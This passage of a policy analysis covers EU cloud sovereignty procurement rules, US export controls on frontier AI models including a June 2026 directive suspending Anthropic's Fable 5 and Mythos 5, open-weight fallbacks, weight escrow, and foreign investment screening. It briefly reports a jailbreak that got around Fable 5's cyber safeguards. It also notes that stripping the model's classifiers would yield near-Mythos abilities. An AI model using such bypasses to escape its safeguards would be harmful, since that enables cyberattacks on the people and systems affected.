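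Cloud providers would go through a separate procedure. For level 1, a provider would assess itself and publish a statement of conformity. For the higher levels, it would need a positive report from an independent auditor. It would then apply to the authority in the member state where it has its head office, which would have 60 days to examine the evidence, not counting any pause for further questions. Authorities in the other member states would have another 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle disputes with a binding decision. A recognised service would appear in a public register and could be sold across the EU at that level.

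If the state chose level 3 for its patient records and the hospitals' current provider did not qualify, the hospitals would have to switch providers within twelve months. The schedule is tight because the authorities that recognise providers do not have to be set up until a year after the Act enters into force, which is also the deadline for the first risk assessments. Recognition could take four months even if nobody objected. Even if a provider had its audit ready on the first day, the hospitals might therefore have only eight months to run a tender and transfer the records.

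Contracting authorities could depart from the required level in three exceptional cases, if they justify it:

- No recognised service can do the job and there is no reasonable alternative, provided that the authority did not cause the shortage by writing the tender too narrowly.
- A similar procurement within the previous year attracted no suitable bidders or bids.
- Compliance would force the authority to buy at disproportionate cost.

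These exemptions could decide how strict the system is in practice. Hospitals could stay with an American provider if level 3 services are scarce or expensive, and the draft does not define when a cost is disproportionate. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the law firm Eubelius expects competitors of the chosen provider to bring legal challenges when authorities use an exemption. That would discourage casual use but also make justified exemptions slower and riskier.

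The draft would also give EU technology a small advantage in tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems. Buyers would have to consider how far a bid strengthens the European supply chain, for example by using software or hardware made in the EU. The European Commission suggests giving this at most 15 of 120 points. A European bidder that scored all 15 against an American rival's 5 would still lose if the rival scored 11 points more on price and quality.

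### What foreign companies could still build and sell

The draft has no ownership rule for building data centres. Each member state where companies are adding capacity would have to designate at least one acceleration zone. Authorities there would have to decide on permits within twelve months and allocate resources on fair and non-discriminatory terms. An American hyperscaler could use these zones like any other company. The Commission could also name strategic projects, which would be eligible for public support if they met two of five criteria. One criterion favours European chips and servers, but none concerns who owns the project.

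This openness follows from the Commission's goal of tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Excluding the companies with the most money and experience would make that much harder. But the openness could also leave Europe with a great deal of compute that its governments have little control over in a crisis.

The assessment of foreign control also excludes hardware. Servers must be located in the EU, but they can contain American-designed chips made in Taiwan, even at level 4. Open Future objects that hardware and software dependencies are closely connected, and wants the assessment to include critical components and their supply chains. If level 4 required European chips, there would probably be no level 4 service for advanced AI, because TSMC dominates the manufacture of AI chips.

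The argument for treating hardware differently is that a supplier can cut off a cloud service overnight, while an installed chip usually keeps working after its maker stops selling to Europe. The effects would be gradual, as the owner went without spare parts and new models. Updates are a risk because a manufacturer could send a faulty or hostile one. The European Commission addresses this partly by having auditors check how providers handle changes to firmware, the low-level software that runs a device.

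Private customers could also buy from whomever they like. Companies in critical sectors such as energy and banking could carry out the same assessment as public bodies, and Virkkunen recommended that they do so, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. After consulting member states, the Commission could later make the assessment compulsory in justified cases and specify measures to reduce the risks. This power would extend the Act well beyond public purchasing, and the Parliament or the Council could block its use within two months.

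### Does the Act exclude American companies or protect their position?

According to Marcelin's briefing, several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The critics are right about its effect at level 3 and above, where an American company cannot qualify by improving its engineering because the test concerns its owners and the laws of their country.

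The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, describes the approach as based on risk and procurement rather than on excluding non-EU providers. That description fits level 1, which would cover most public activities, and the private market. It fits less well for hospitals or courts that need level 3, where most American providers would be excluded unless an exemption applied. The United States also sets nationality conditions in its AI policy. The European Commission cites a federal programme that supports exports of complete AI packages, including hardware, cloud services and networking, which only American providers may supply. The parallel is inexact because the programme helps sellers abroad and does not restrict what American agencies buy.

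American companies could also lose customers that the rules do not apply to. The European Commission expects private firms in regulated industries to copy the requirements for public bodies. A bank, for example, might choose a level 3 provider because its supervisor would ask fewer questions.

Warso and Irion, writing for Open Future, make the opposite criticism, that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. They think American companies could keep competing for the 70 per cent of activities at level 1, and level 2 would leave room for their "sovereign cloud" partnerships. They also recommend that public bodies use several suppliers by default and choose open-source software first, whereas the draft only requires them to consider several suppliers and encourages open source.

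The Commission argues that a limited regime is proportionate because most public services do not need the highest protection, and stricter rules for all of them would raise costs without much gain in security. This is persuasive if the aim is to protect the most sensitive functions from a cut-off. It is less persuasive if the aim is to rebuild a European industry, because providers need large and regular orders to match the hyperscalers' scale. The Commission's text pursues both aims. The share of activities at levels 3 and 4 is also a poor guide to their share of spending, since a few defence and health contracts could be worth more, or much less, than thousands of small municipal ones.

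Both criticisms can be correct, since the Act could exclude American companies from a few sensitive contracts while barely affecting their position in the rest of the market. Which effect is larger would depend mainly on how auditors treat American subsidiaries at level 2 and how many activities governments place at level 3.

Warso and Irion also argue that level 1 could become a ceiling. The Commission's explanatory text calls it a minimum requirement, but Article 30 says only that public bodies outside the public-order category "shall use" services recognised at level 1. Services at higher levels would also meet the level 1 criteria, so they could compete for these contracts. It is less clear whether a city council could require a European-owned provider for its school records if the national assessment had placed schools at level 1. Warso and Irion want the Act to allow this explicitly.

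## Requirements on model weights: licences, withdrawal and keeping a copy

The EU's assurance levels do not cover the AI model that a cloud service delivers. A government that wants control over the model has to set requirements for its weights, which are easy to copy.

A rule that weights must stay in the country can bind only those who lawfully hold the file: the developer's staff, the cloud companies that host it, and customers with a licensed copy. Most users never receive the weights, so a developer could obey a ban on exporting them and still serve users worldwide. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that users abroad gain access to the capability without possessing the technology. A government concerned about what foreigners can do with a model therefore has to restrict the service too.

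A government can more easily shut off a model that runs only on its developer's servers than stop copies of published weights from spreading. The R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. That rules out controlling published weights, but a private model's chokepoint is its developer's servers, and the US government used it in June 2026.

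### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved partners for defensive security work.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before any export, re-export or domestic transfer of either model to a "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company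 had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. Sorting users by nationality would have been hard even with a little more time, because many customers build a model into their own software through an API (a connection between programs). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a request can come from an internal tool or an automated agent as well as from a person who logs in. To comply, the developer would have to know the nationality of whoever is behind each of those tools.

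On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards returned first because the government could choose who used it.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and no procedure for notice or appeal.

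### The reasons, and the power behind them

Lutnick gave no reason in the first letter. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, summarises a fuller account by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that he thought could make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model.

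Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested other models on the same task. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. If those tests are right, the directive could not have kept this ability from anyone abroad.

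They do not settle whether Fable 5 was safe to sell. The government's larger fear was that a broader jailbreak would give users access to the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

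Some observers suspected a political motive. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February after a dispute over military uses (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*), and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. The suspicion is harder to sustain because, on the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

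The government did all this without using a shareholding, a board seat or a court order. An investor who could take a developer's best product off the market overnight would very probably have control under the CFIUS definition. The settlement also gave officials a good deal that a shareholder might have wanted, including earlier access to new models for testing, dedicated Anthropic staff and a significant allocation of the company's computing power. (Powers to review a model before release are a separate tool.)

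But an order about foreigners also cut off American customers, and each further day of it harmed both sides. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US industry. The order also worked only because Anthropic had kept its weights private. If the company had published them, nobody Lutnick wrote to could have switched the model off.

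### Is remote access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a power to tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The second is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

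Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Commerce Department has regularly sent such letters, known as "is informed" letters, to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. A letter that covers all foreigners is new. It is hard to see how a risk from a short list of countries justifies a licence requirement for ordinary people from other countries, such as Canada.

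The dispute depends on what is being exported, and Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But users of an online service never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly affect the developer's foreign staff, perhaps including the engineers who would repair the flaw. Outputs might also count, because export law covers information "necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and an answer containing a working hacking tool might qualify. That theory supports a ban on dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign access only if the developer's filters do not work. The government's case is weakest for access to the running model.

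Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects the argument that giving someone access to the model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A user of Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

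The government's best reply is that if a rival can use distillation to rebuild much of a model from its answers, access may be nearly as good as possession. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the rules leave object code out of deemed exports. This analogy is persuasive as a reading of the rules but less reassuring as policy, since distillation can be automated and Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers do it to its models.

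A further difficulty for the government is that BIS took the view, in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the government lacked that power.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Among other things, they asked whether the department had followed the public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies, and whether models still on sale had the same abilities. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Lutnick withdrew the directive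 a week later.

BIS has since claimed authority over remote access to chips. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, a seller needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters or a parent in China or certain other countries more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act has not become law, and questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. Still, officials can attach conditions to a chip shipped to Malaysia because it is an exported item, whereas a model that stays on a server in Virginia gives them no export to attach conditions to.

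### The 2025 framework and its threshold

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" framework, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and some model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework was meant to encourage AI development in friendly countries and draw businesses towards American standards.

Countries fell into three tiers. Companies in the 18 first-tier countries, such as Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, could get chips almost freely. China and other adversaries were in the third tier, where the restrictions were close to a ban. All other countries were in the second tier and faced limits on quantity. EU members were split between tiers, with France in the first and Poland in the second.

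The framework also limited where companies could build. A cloud company could get one approval for its data centres around the world if it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in first-tier countries and no more than 7 per cent in any single second-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. These requirements depended on where the compute was and where the company had its headquarters, and a state could impose them without owning any of the machines.

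The rule set a threshold for model weights of 10^26 operations, or calculations, used in training. Closed-weight models above that threshold needed a licence for export to most of the world, and applications would face a presumption of refusal, according to Mondaq's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule made an exception for trusted destinations, exempted open-weight models of any size, and covered weights that developers abroad produced on chips made with American technology.

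BIS never enforced any of the framework. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the framework. It formally did so only with the November 2026 chip rule, which also removed the control on weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The threshold would probably have become less effective over time, because a fixed number of operations exempts more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose developers need half as many operations each year to reach the same ability. After t years, a threshold of T operations would exempt models that would have needed up to T × 2^t operations at the start. If T is 10^26, that is 8 × 10^26 after three years, or eight times the original limit. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would also cover more and more ordinary models.

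A test of what a model can do avoids this problem. But a developer cannot be sure of the result before the model exists, whereas it can count operations in advance. The June directive had neither advantage because it just named two models. As a compromise, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and then publish a control that applies to every developer.

### Open-weight models as a fallback

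A state that already has the weights on its own machines can ignore most of these restrictions. US export rules have not covered published weights, largely because nobody can contain them after release. Having its own copy also gives the state privacy. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, which takes the American perspective, notes that developers cannot tell how others use weights that run locally.

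The hardware for a minimal fallback is modest. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them can hold one copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at one byte per weight. Running the model requires more chips for working memory, and serving a whole civil service requires many times more.

Tests of Kimi K3's hacking ability give some indication of how good a fallback it is. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the tests and published the results on 23 July 2026, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn 41 recent flaws in a browser engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It trailed the closed models by more than those eight points.

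| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench flaws taken to the most severe outcome, running any code the attacker likes | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through a simulated company network of 32 steps | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete runs through that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap. The overall score for Kimi K3 also comes from a single benchmark. Even so, a ministry that lost its American model and had to defend its networks with Kimi K3 would be noticeably worse off, though it might see little difference when translating letters or summarising case files.

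The June shutdown is a weak test of open weights as a fallback, because it lasted 18 days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Open weights would matter much more in a cut-off that covered every American model for a year. But no one is obliged to publish the next version, so a state that relies on open weights depends on Moonshot, and on Beijing, to keep releasing them.

Use of these models was growing well before June. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put Chinese open-weight models at under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models, in late 2024, and at about 61 per cent of traffic among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers switch models readily, so the figure overstates these models' share of the wider market. Graylin and Rosenwasser also interpret the Chinese company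 Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the directive. The release came one day after the directive, so Z.ai had time to change its advertising but hardly enough to prepare a model.

### American restrictions on Chinese weights

Some American politicians want to close this route in the United States. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China, and in June 2025 members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep federal agencies from using models from China and other adversaries. Supporters of such limits can point partly to safety. The British and American evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf. Running the model on a domestic server keeps data away from China but does not remove flaws or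 deliberate tricks from the weights.

Opponents argue that a ban would deprive law-abiding firms of a cheap model while attackers kept their copies. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that American attempts to deny China access to technology pushed it to build a cheaper, open alternative in the first place.

A ban on federal purchases would not bind a foreign ministry of health. The US could instead put pressure on the ministry through its chips, which may be part of why Woodward and Rogoyski call the open-weight hedge more politically exposed than people assume. The November chip rule does not appear to go that far. A Malaysian data centre that sold computing power to Moonshot would count towards the threshold, but one that ran Kimi K3 for the Malaysian government apparently would not, because no Chinese company would be using the chips. BIS could change that by redrafting one definition.

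### Licensed copies and escrow

A government could instead ask a leading American developer for a licensed copy of a private model and run it on domestic hardware. The service would then keep running despite a broken cable, a price dispute or an order like the one in June. Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic and concerned transfers, so it would not obviously have stopped a ministry from using a file it already had, but updates and technical help would have ended.

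Developers have good reasons to refuse customers a copy of the weights. Each copy is another place someone could steal them from. Many of Fable 5's safeguards are outside the file, in separate classifiers and in monitoring that depends on Anthropic keeping customers' data for 30 days. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, a customer who held the file and removed the classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5. That would probably concern the American government more than the developer's shareholders.

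Escrow is a compromise between relying on the developer's service and keeping a copy of the weights. The developer deposits the weights with a third party, who releases them to the customer only if a specified event occurs, such as bankruptcy or a withdrawal of service. Software buyers have long used this arrangement for source code. For a frontier model, the deposit would have to include the software that runs it, the safeguards and every new version, and the third party would need to test that the package works. The customer would also have to keep enough chips ready or find them during a crisis.

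Choosing the escrow agent is the hard part. An American agent would have to obey an American order not to release the file. Depositing the weights with an agent in Geneva would be an export, the one case in which export law clearly applies, so Washington would have to allow it beforehand. Handing the file to the customer would be a re-export or a local transfer, and Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered both. Commerce could also write to the agent if the agent had American business to lose. Escrow therefore protects the customer well if the developer fails or changes its prices, but poorly against the developer's government, unless that government has also signed the escrow agreement.

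## Requirements on developers: foreign investors, takeovers and departures

A rule that keeps weights in the country does little if a foreign company can buy the developer that will train the next model. The company might only need to hire the developer's best researchers, and a large investor can gain influence because the developer needs its money. The main legal defence is investment screening, which lets a government review foreign investments and block them, undo them or attach conditions. Screening works well against takeovers, but it only partly covers minority investments and barely covers recruitment.

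### How a review works

If a foreign cloud company agrees to buy 30 per cent of a developer, its lawyers first check whether the developer's sector and the size of the stake make a filing compulsory. If so, the parties usually have to wait for approval before they complete the deal. If not, they may file anyway, because a clearance protects them from a later challenge. The authority can generally also review a deal that nobody reported.

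Officials then examine both the buyer and the target. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Foreign Investment Screening Regulation* (2026) summarises the minimum criteria in the EU's revised rules, including the effect on the supply of critical technologies, opaque ownership, and whether the buyer complied with other member states' conditions. Another criterion is whether the buyer's home country can force it to disclose information. This looks aimed mainly at China, but an official could also cite the US CLOUD Act when reviewing an American buyer.

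The review ends in approval, approval with conditions, or a prohibition. Conditions might require a developer to keep its research in the country or deny the investor's staff access to the model weights, much like the American remedies for defence contractors. If the deal has already closed, the authority can order the buyer to sell. Chinese officials can also order the parties to restore the situation that existed before the deal, according to Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, an analysis by a partner at the Beijing law firm JunHe.

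The normal review timetable totals 105 calendar days in the United States and 105 working days in Britain and China. China allows 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special one, and can extend the last stage. The EU rules limit the first phase to 45 days and set no deadline for the second.

### Four systems compared

The EU regulation entered into force in July 2026 but applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, national rules decide.

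| | United States | United Kingdom | EU, from 2028 | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI a named sector? | No; developers qualify through critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive personal data | Yes | Yes, for some general-purpose models | Not by name; officials can use "key technologies" or "important information technology" |
| Is filing compulsory? | For some critical-technology firms and some buyers with government backing | Yes, when a stake passes 25 per cent of shares or votes | Yes | Yes, if the buyer gains actual control; in military sectors, whatever the stake |
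| Do minority stakes count? | Yes, if they bring control or, in sensitive businesses, a board seat, technical information or a say in key decisions | Yes; ministers can also review smaller stakes that give material influence | Yes, if they give real influence; purely financial stakes are exempt | Yes, if they give material influence over decisions, staff, finance or technology |
| Can officials undo a closed deal? | Yes, if the committee never cleared it | Yes; a deal that skipped a compulsory filing is void | Yes, for up to five years | Yes |

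The National Law Review's *Harmonised, But Not Uniform* (2026) calls the EU's AI category deliberately narrow. It covers general-purpose models suited to defence or space, and those that pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes a systemic risk when a model's training uses more than 10^25 operations. The category leaves out most start-ups but should cover every frontier developer, including one that only does research. A company that builds products on other firms' models would probably not have to file, but a national authority could still call in the deal for review.

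EU member states still make the final decision on foreign takeovers, so France would decide whether an American company could buy Mistral, the leading French developer. According to Barth, Kemp and Coleman (2026) of the law firm Linklaters, the Commission could propose conditions, and France would have to explain any disagreement in writing but would not have to follow the advice. National authorities already block American buyers. In May 2026, for example, the Dutch government prohibited Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that hosts the Netherlands' digital identity platform.

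The new rules are less settled on minority stakes. Mondaq's *EU Adopts New FDI Screening Regulation* describes a test of "effective participation" that covers any deal giving the investor material influence over the target's commercial policy. Wolters Kluwer finds that it is still unclear how the rules treat holdings short of decisive influence, which the Commission has promised to address in guidelines.

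In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data company, and recruited its chief executive to lead a new AI team (Fortune, 2025). Meta received 49 per cent of the company but no votes. A foreign investor that copied this structure in Britain would have to file, because the British threshold counts shares as well as votes. In the EU, officials would have to decide whether a shareholder that had no votes but employed the company's former chief executive had real influence.

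### The Manus case

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*. Its product, Manus, is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or writing software with little supervision. The company's software directs Western models, and the company does not train its own, according to Crellin (2026), *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In July 2025 it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where the parent company reincorporated. Crellin notes that the move avoided American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad.

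Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for a reported price of more than $2 billion. It announced that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. These promises addressed Washington's likely objections and probably made the deal look worse in Beijing. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would investigate the purchase. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* cites a Financial Times report that the authorities barred two of the three co-founders from leaving China during the investigation.

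On 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus in a single sentence and told the parties to withdraw from it. It gave no reasons and did not name Meta (Chan, Leung and Chan 2026, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*). Meta replied that the transaction had "complied fully with applicable law". Zhou thinks this is probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in Chinese AI since the current rules took effect in 2021.

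According to Zhou, officials gave more weight to where the company's value came from than to its Singapore parent. Engineers had developed the technology largely in China, the founders were Chinese, and the product had used data connected to China. On this reasoning, the move to Singapore may even have counted against the company, because it looked like an attempt to evade review. European rules would be harder to apply to a company that had already left, since they depend on a target in the EU, but they could cover the departure itself. Barth and colleagues point out that an internal reorganisation loses its exemption if it adds a new non-EU company to the chain of owners.

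China prohibited Meta from keeping Butterfly Effect, whose product ran on American models, yet it lets anyone download Kimi K3, a model far closer to the frontier than anything Butterfly Effect had built. Beijing evidently cared more about losing a team to an American rival than about foreigners copying a finished product.

### Undoing a finished takeover

By April, Manus staff had moved into Meta's Singapore offices, the earlier investors had received their money, and Meta had built much of Manus's technology into its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*. The newspaper calls the reversal of a major deal within months of completion virtually unheard of. American officials had forced sales before, including in 2020, when the Chinese company Kunlun sold the dating app Grindr under pressure from CFIUS. But unlike Kunlun, which only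 had to find a buyer, Meta had to separate a company it had already begun to absorb.

In June Meta stopped sharing data with Manus, shut Manus staff out of its internal systems and told its own employees not to use Manus's product for company projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) relayed a report that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, three of the early investors that Meta had paid out, planned to buy it back for $2 billion.

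On 11 August Manus announced that it would delete some users' data created since the day of the takeover, to satisfy regulators in "specific jurisdictions". Those users had until 23 August to download a copy, which they could restore through a website from 25 August. Manus became independent again on 1 September with its three founders still in charge.

On 8 October, after Meta's exit, Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and the three early investors (AsiaOne, *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit*, 2026). Its annual revenue rate had reportedly grown from $100 million at the time of the takeover to about $500 million in June. UA.News' *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped* cites an earlier report that the new round could value the company at $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid.

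The order had its intended effect on ownership, but it could not remove the knowledge Meta's engineers had gained in the roughly five months before the June cut-off, and it did not by itself move the staff back to China. Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated there, partly to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, but a source told Reuters that the listing process would not start before 2027.

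The order also would not have worked equally well for every government. A Chinese agency had no obvious way to compel Meta, a Californian company, to give up a Singaporean one. But two of the founders were in China, and Meta sells billions of dollars of advertising a year to Chinese companies. A smaller state could write the same power into its law, but a foreign buyer might ignore it.

### Chinese limits on American money and on travel

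Three days before the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that Chinese regulators had told several private technology firms to refuse American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The firms included the model developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, according to AsiaOne's *China to curb US investment in tech companies, Bloomberg News reports*. Regulators also did not want ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to approve sales of existing shares to American investors without permission.

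The guidance covers small foreign stakes that the published screening rules do not. Outside the military sectors, those rules require a filing only when the foreign investor gains control, so a venture fund can buy 3 per cent of a start-up without filing. The government has not published what it will approve under the guidance, so founders cannot check in advance. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have also limited American investment in certain Chinese AI systems, chips and quantum technology.

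In May, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was also requiring AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad. China has long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives at state firms, but extending this to private companies is unusual. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, so a researcher may need approval when a more senior manager does not, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.

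In September, China extended its exit restrictions to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, requiring them to get approval even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. New exit rules that took effect on 15 September gave the policy a firmer legal basis. They allow officials to stop anyone who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security from leaving, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

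In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models over the internet, but a company would face controls when it licensed the technology abroad or installed it on foreign servers (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered their open releases and overseas licences. If the proposal becomes law, a start-up that wanted to move abroad as Manus did might need permission to take its software with it, even if it had no foreign buyer yet.

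### Foreign state funds in American developers

American developers have taken money from several foreign governments' investment funds. Anthropic named GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, as joint lead of its $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, among the co-leads. GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority had joined its $13 billion round in September 2025. MGX has invested in OpenAI since 2024. In December 2024 xAI listed MGX and the state funds of Qatar and Oman among its investors. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and received SpaceX shares in exchange for its stake. SpaceX holds classified contracts, so the rules on foreign influence over defence contractors now apply to xAI's owner.

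Anthropic's announcements did not give each fund's holding, but the amounts raised and the valuations set an upper limit. In February, investors bought 7.9 per cent of the company for $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion. The September round sold 7.1 per cent. Dozens of investors took part, but even a single fund that bought every share in both rounds would have had only about 15 per cent, well below the 25 per cent that counts as a substantial interest under the CFIUS rules.

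The rights attached to one early Gulf stake are better documented because the shares passed through a bankruptcy court. In March 2024 an Abu Dhabi company linked to the state fund Mubadala agreed to pay about $500 million for non-voting Anthropic shares that had belonged to the failed crypto exchange FTX. According to CNBC, Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

Both leading developers also have structures that make it hard for any investor to take over the board. A trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of the company it controls. A state fund without a board seat, access to technical information or a say in important decisions would generally fall outside CFIUS's powers, even in a sensitive business. The American rules therefore depend mostly on the rights an investor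 gets, whereas the Chinese guidance depends on where the money comes from.

The weakness of the American approach is that a developer can depend on an investor who has no formal rights. In a July 2025 message to staff that Wired published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the prospect of money in future funding rounds gives Gulf funds some soft power over the company. Screening would not detect this influence, since no single transaction creates it. The case against stricter rules is that training runs are expensive, so a developer barred from using these funds might fall behind one that could use them. A fund holding a few per cent also has little leverage while other investors are eager to replace it.

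### Does screening keep know-how at home?

Supporters of screening can cite Manus, whose team would have stayed part of Meta without the order. The founders lost less than many people expected because Chinese investors were ready to replace Meta. Founders in countries with less domestic capital may lose more.

Researchers are also moving to China. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* mentions Song Yuhang, an AI chip researcher who trained at Oxford and recently joined Nanjing University, and Da Bo, a semiconductor researcher who had worked in Japan. These cases are weak evidence of the new restrictions' effect, since the researchers probably decided to return before the restrictions began, and the number of AI scholars moving to the United States started falling years earlier. Better salaries and laboratories in China could explain both the returns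 and the fall.

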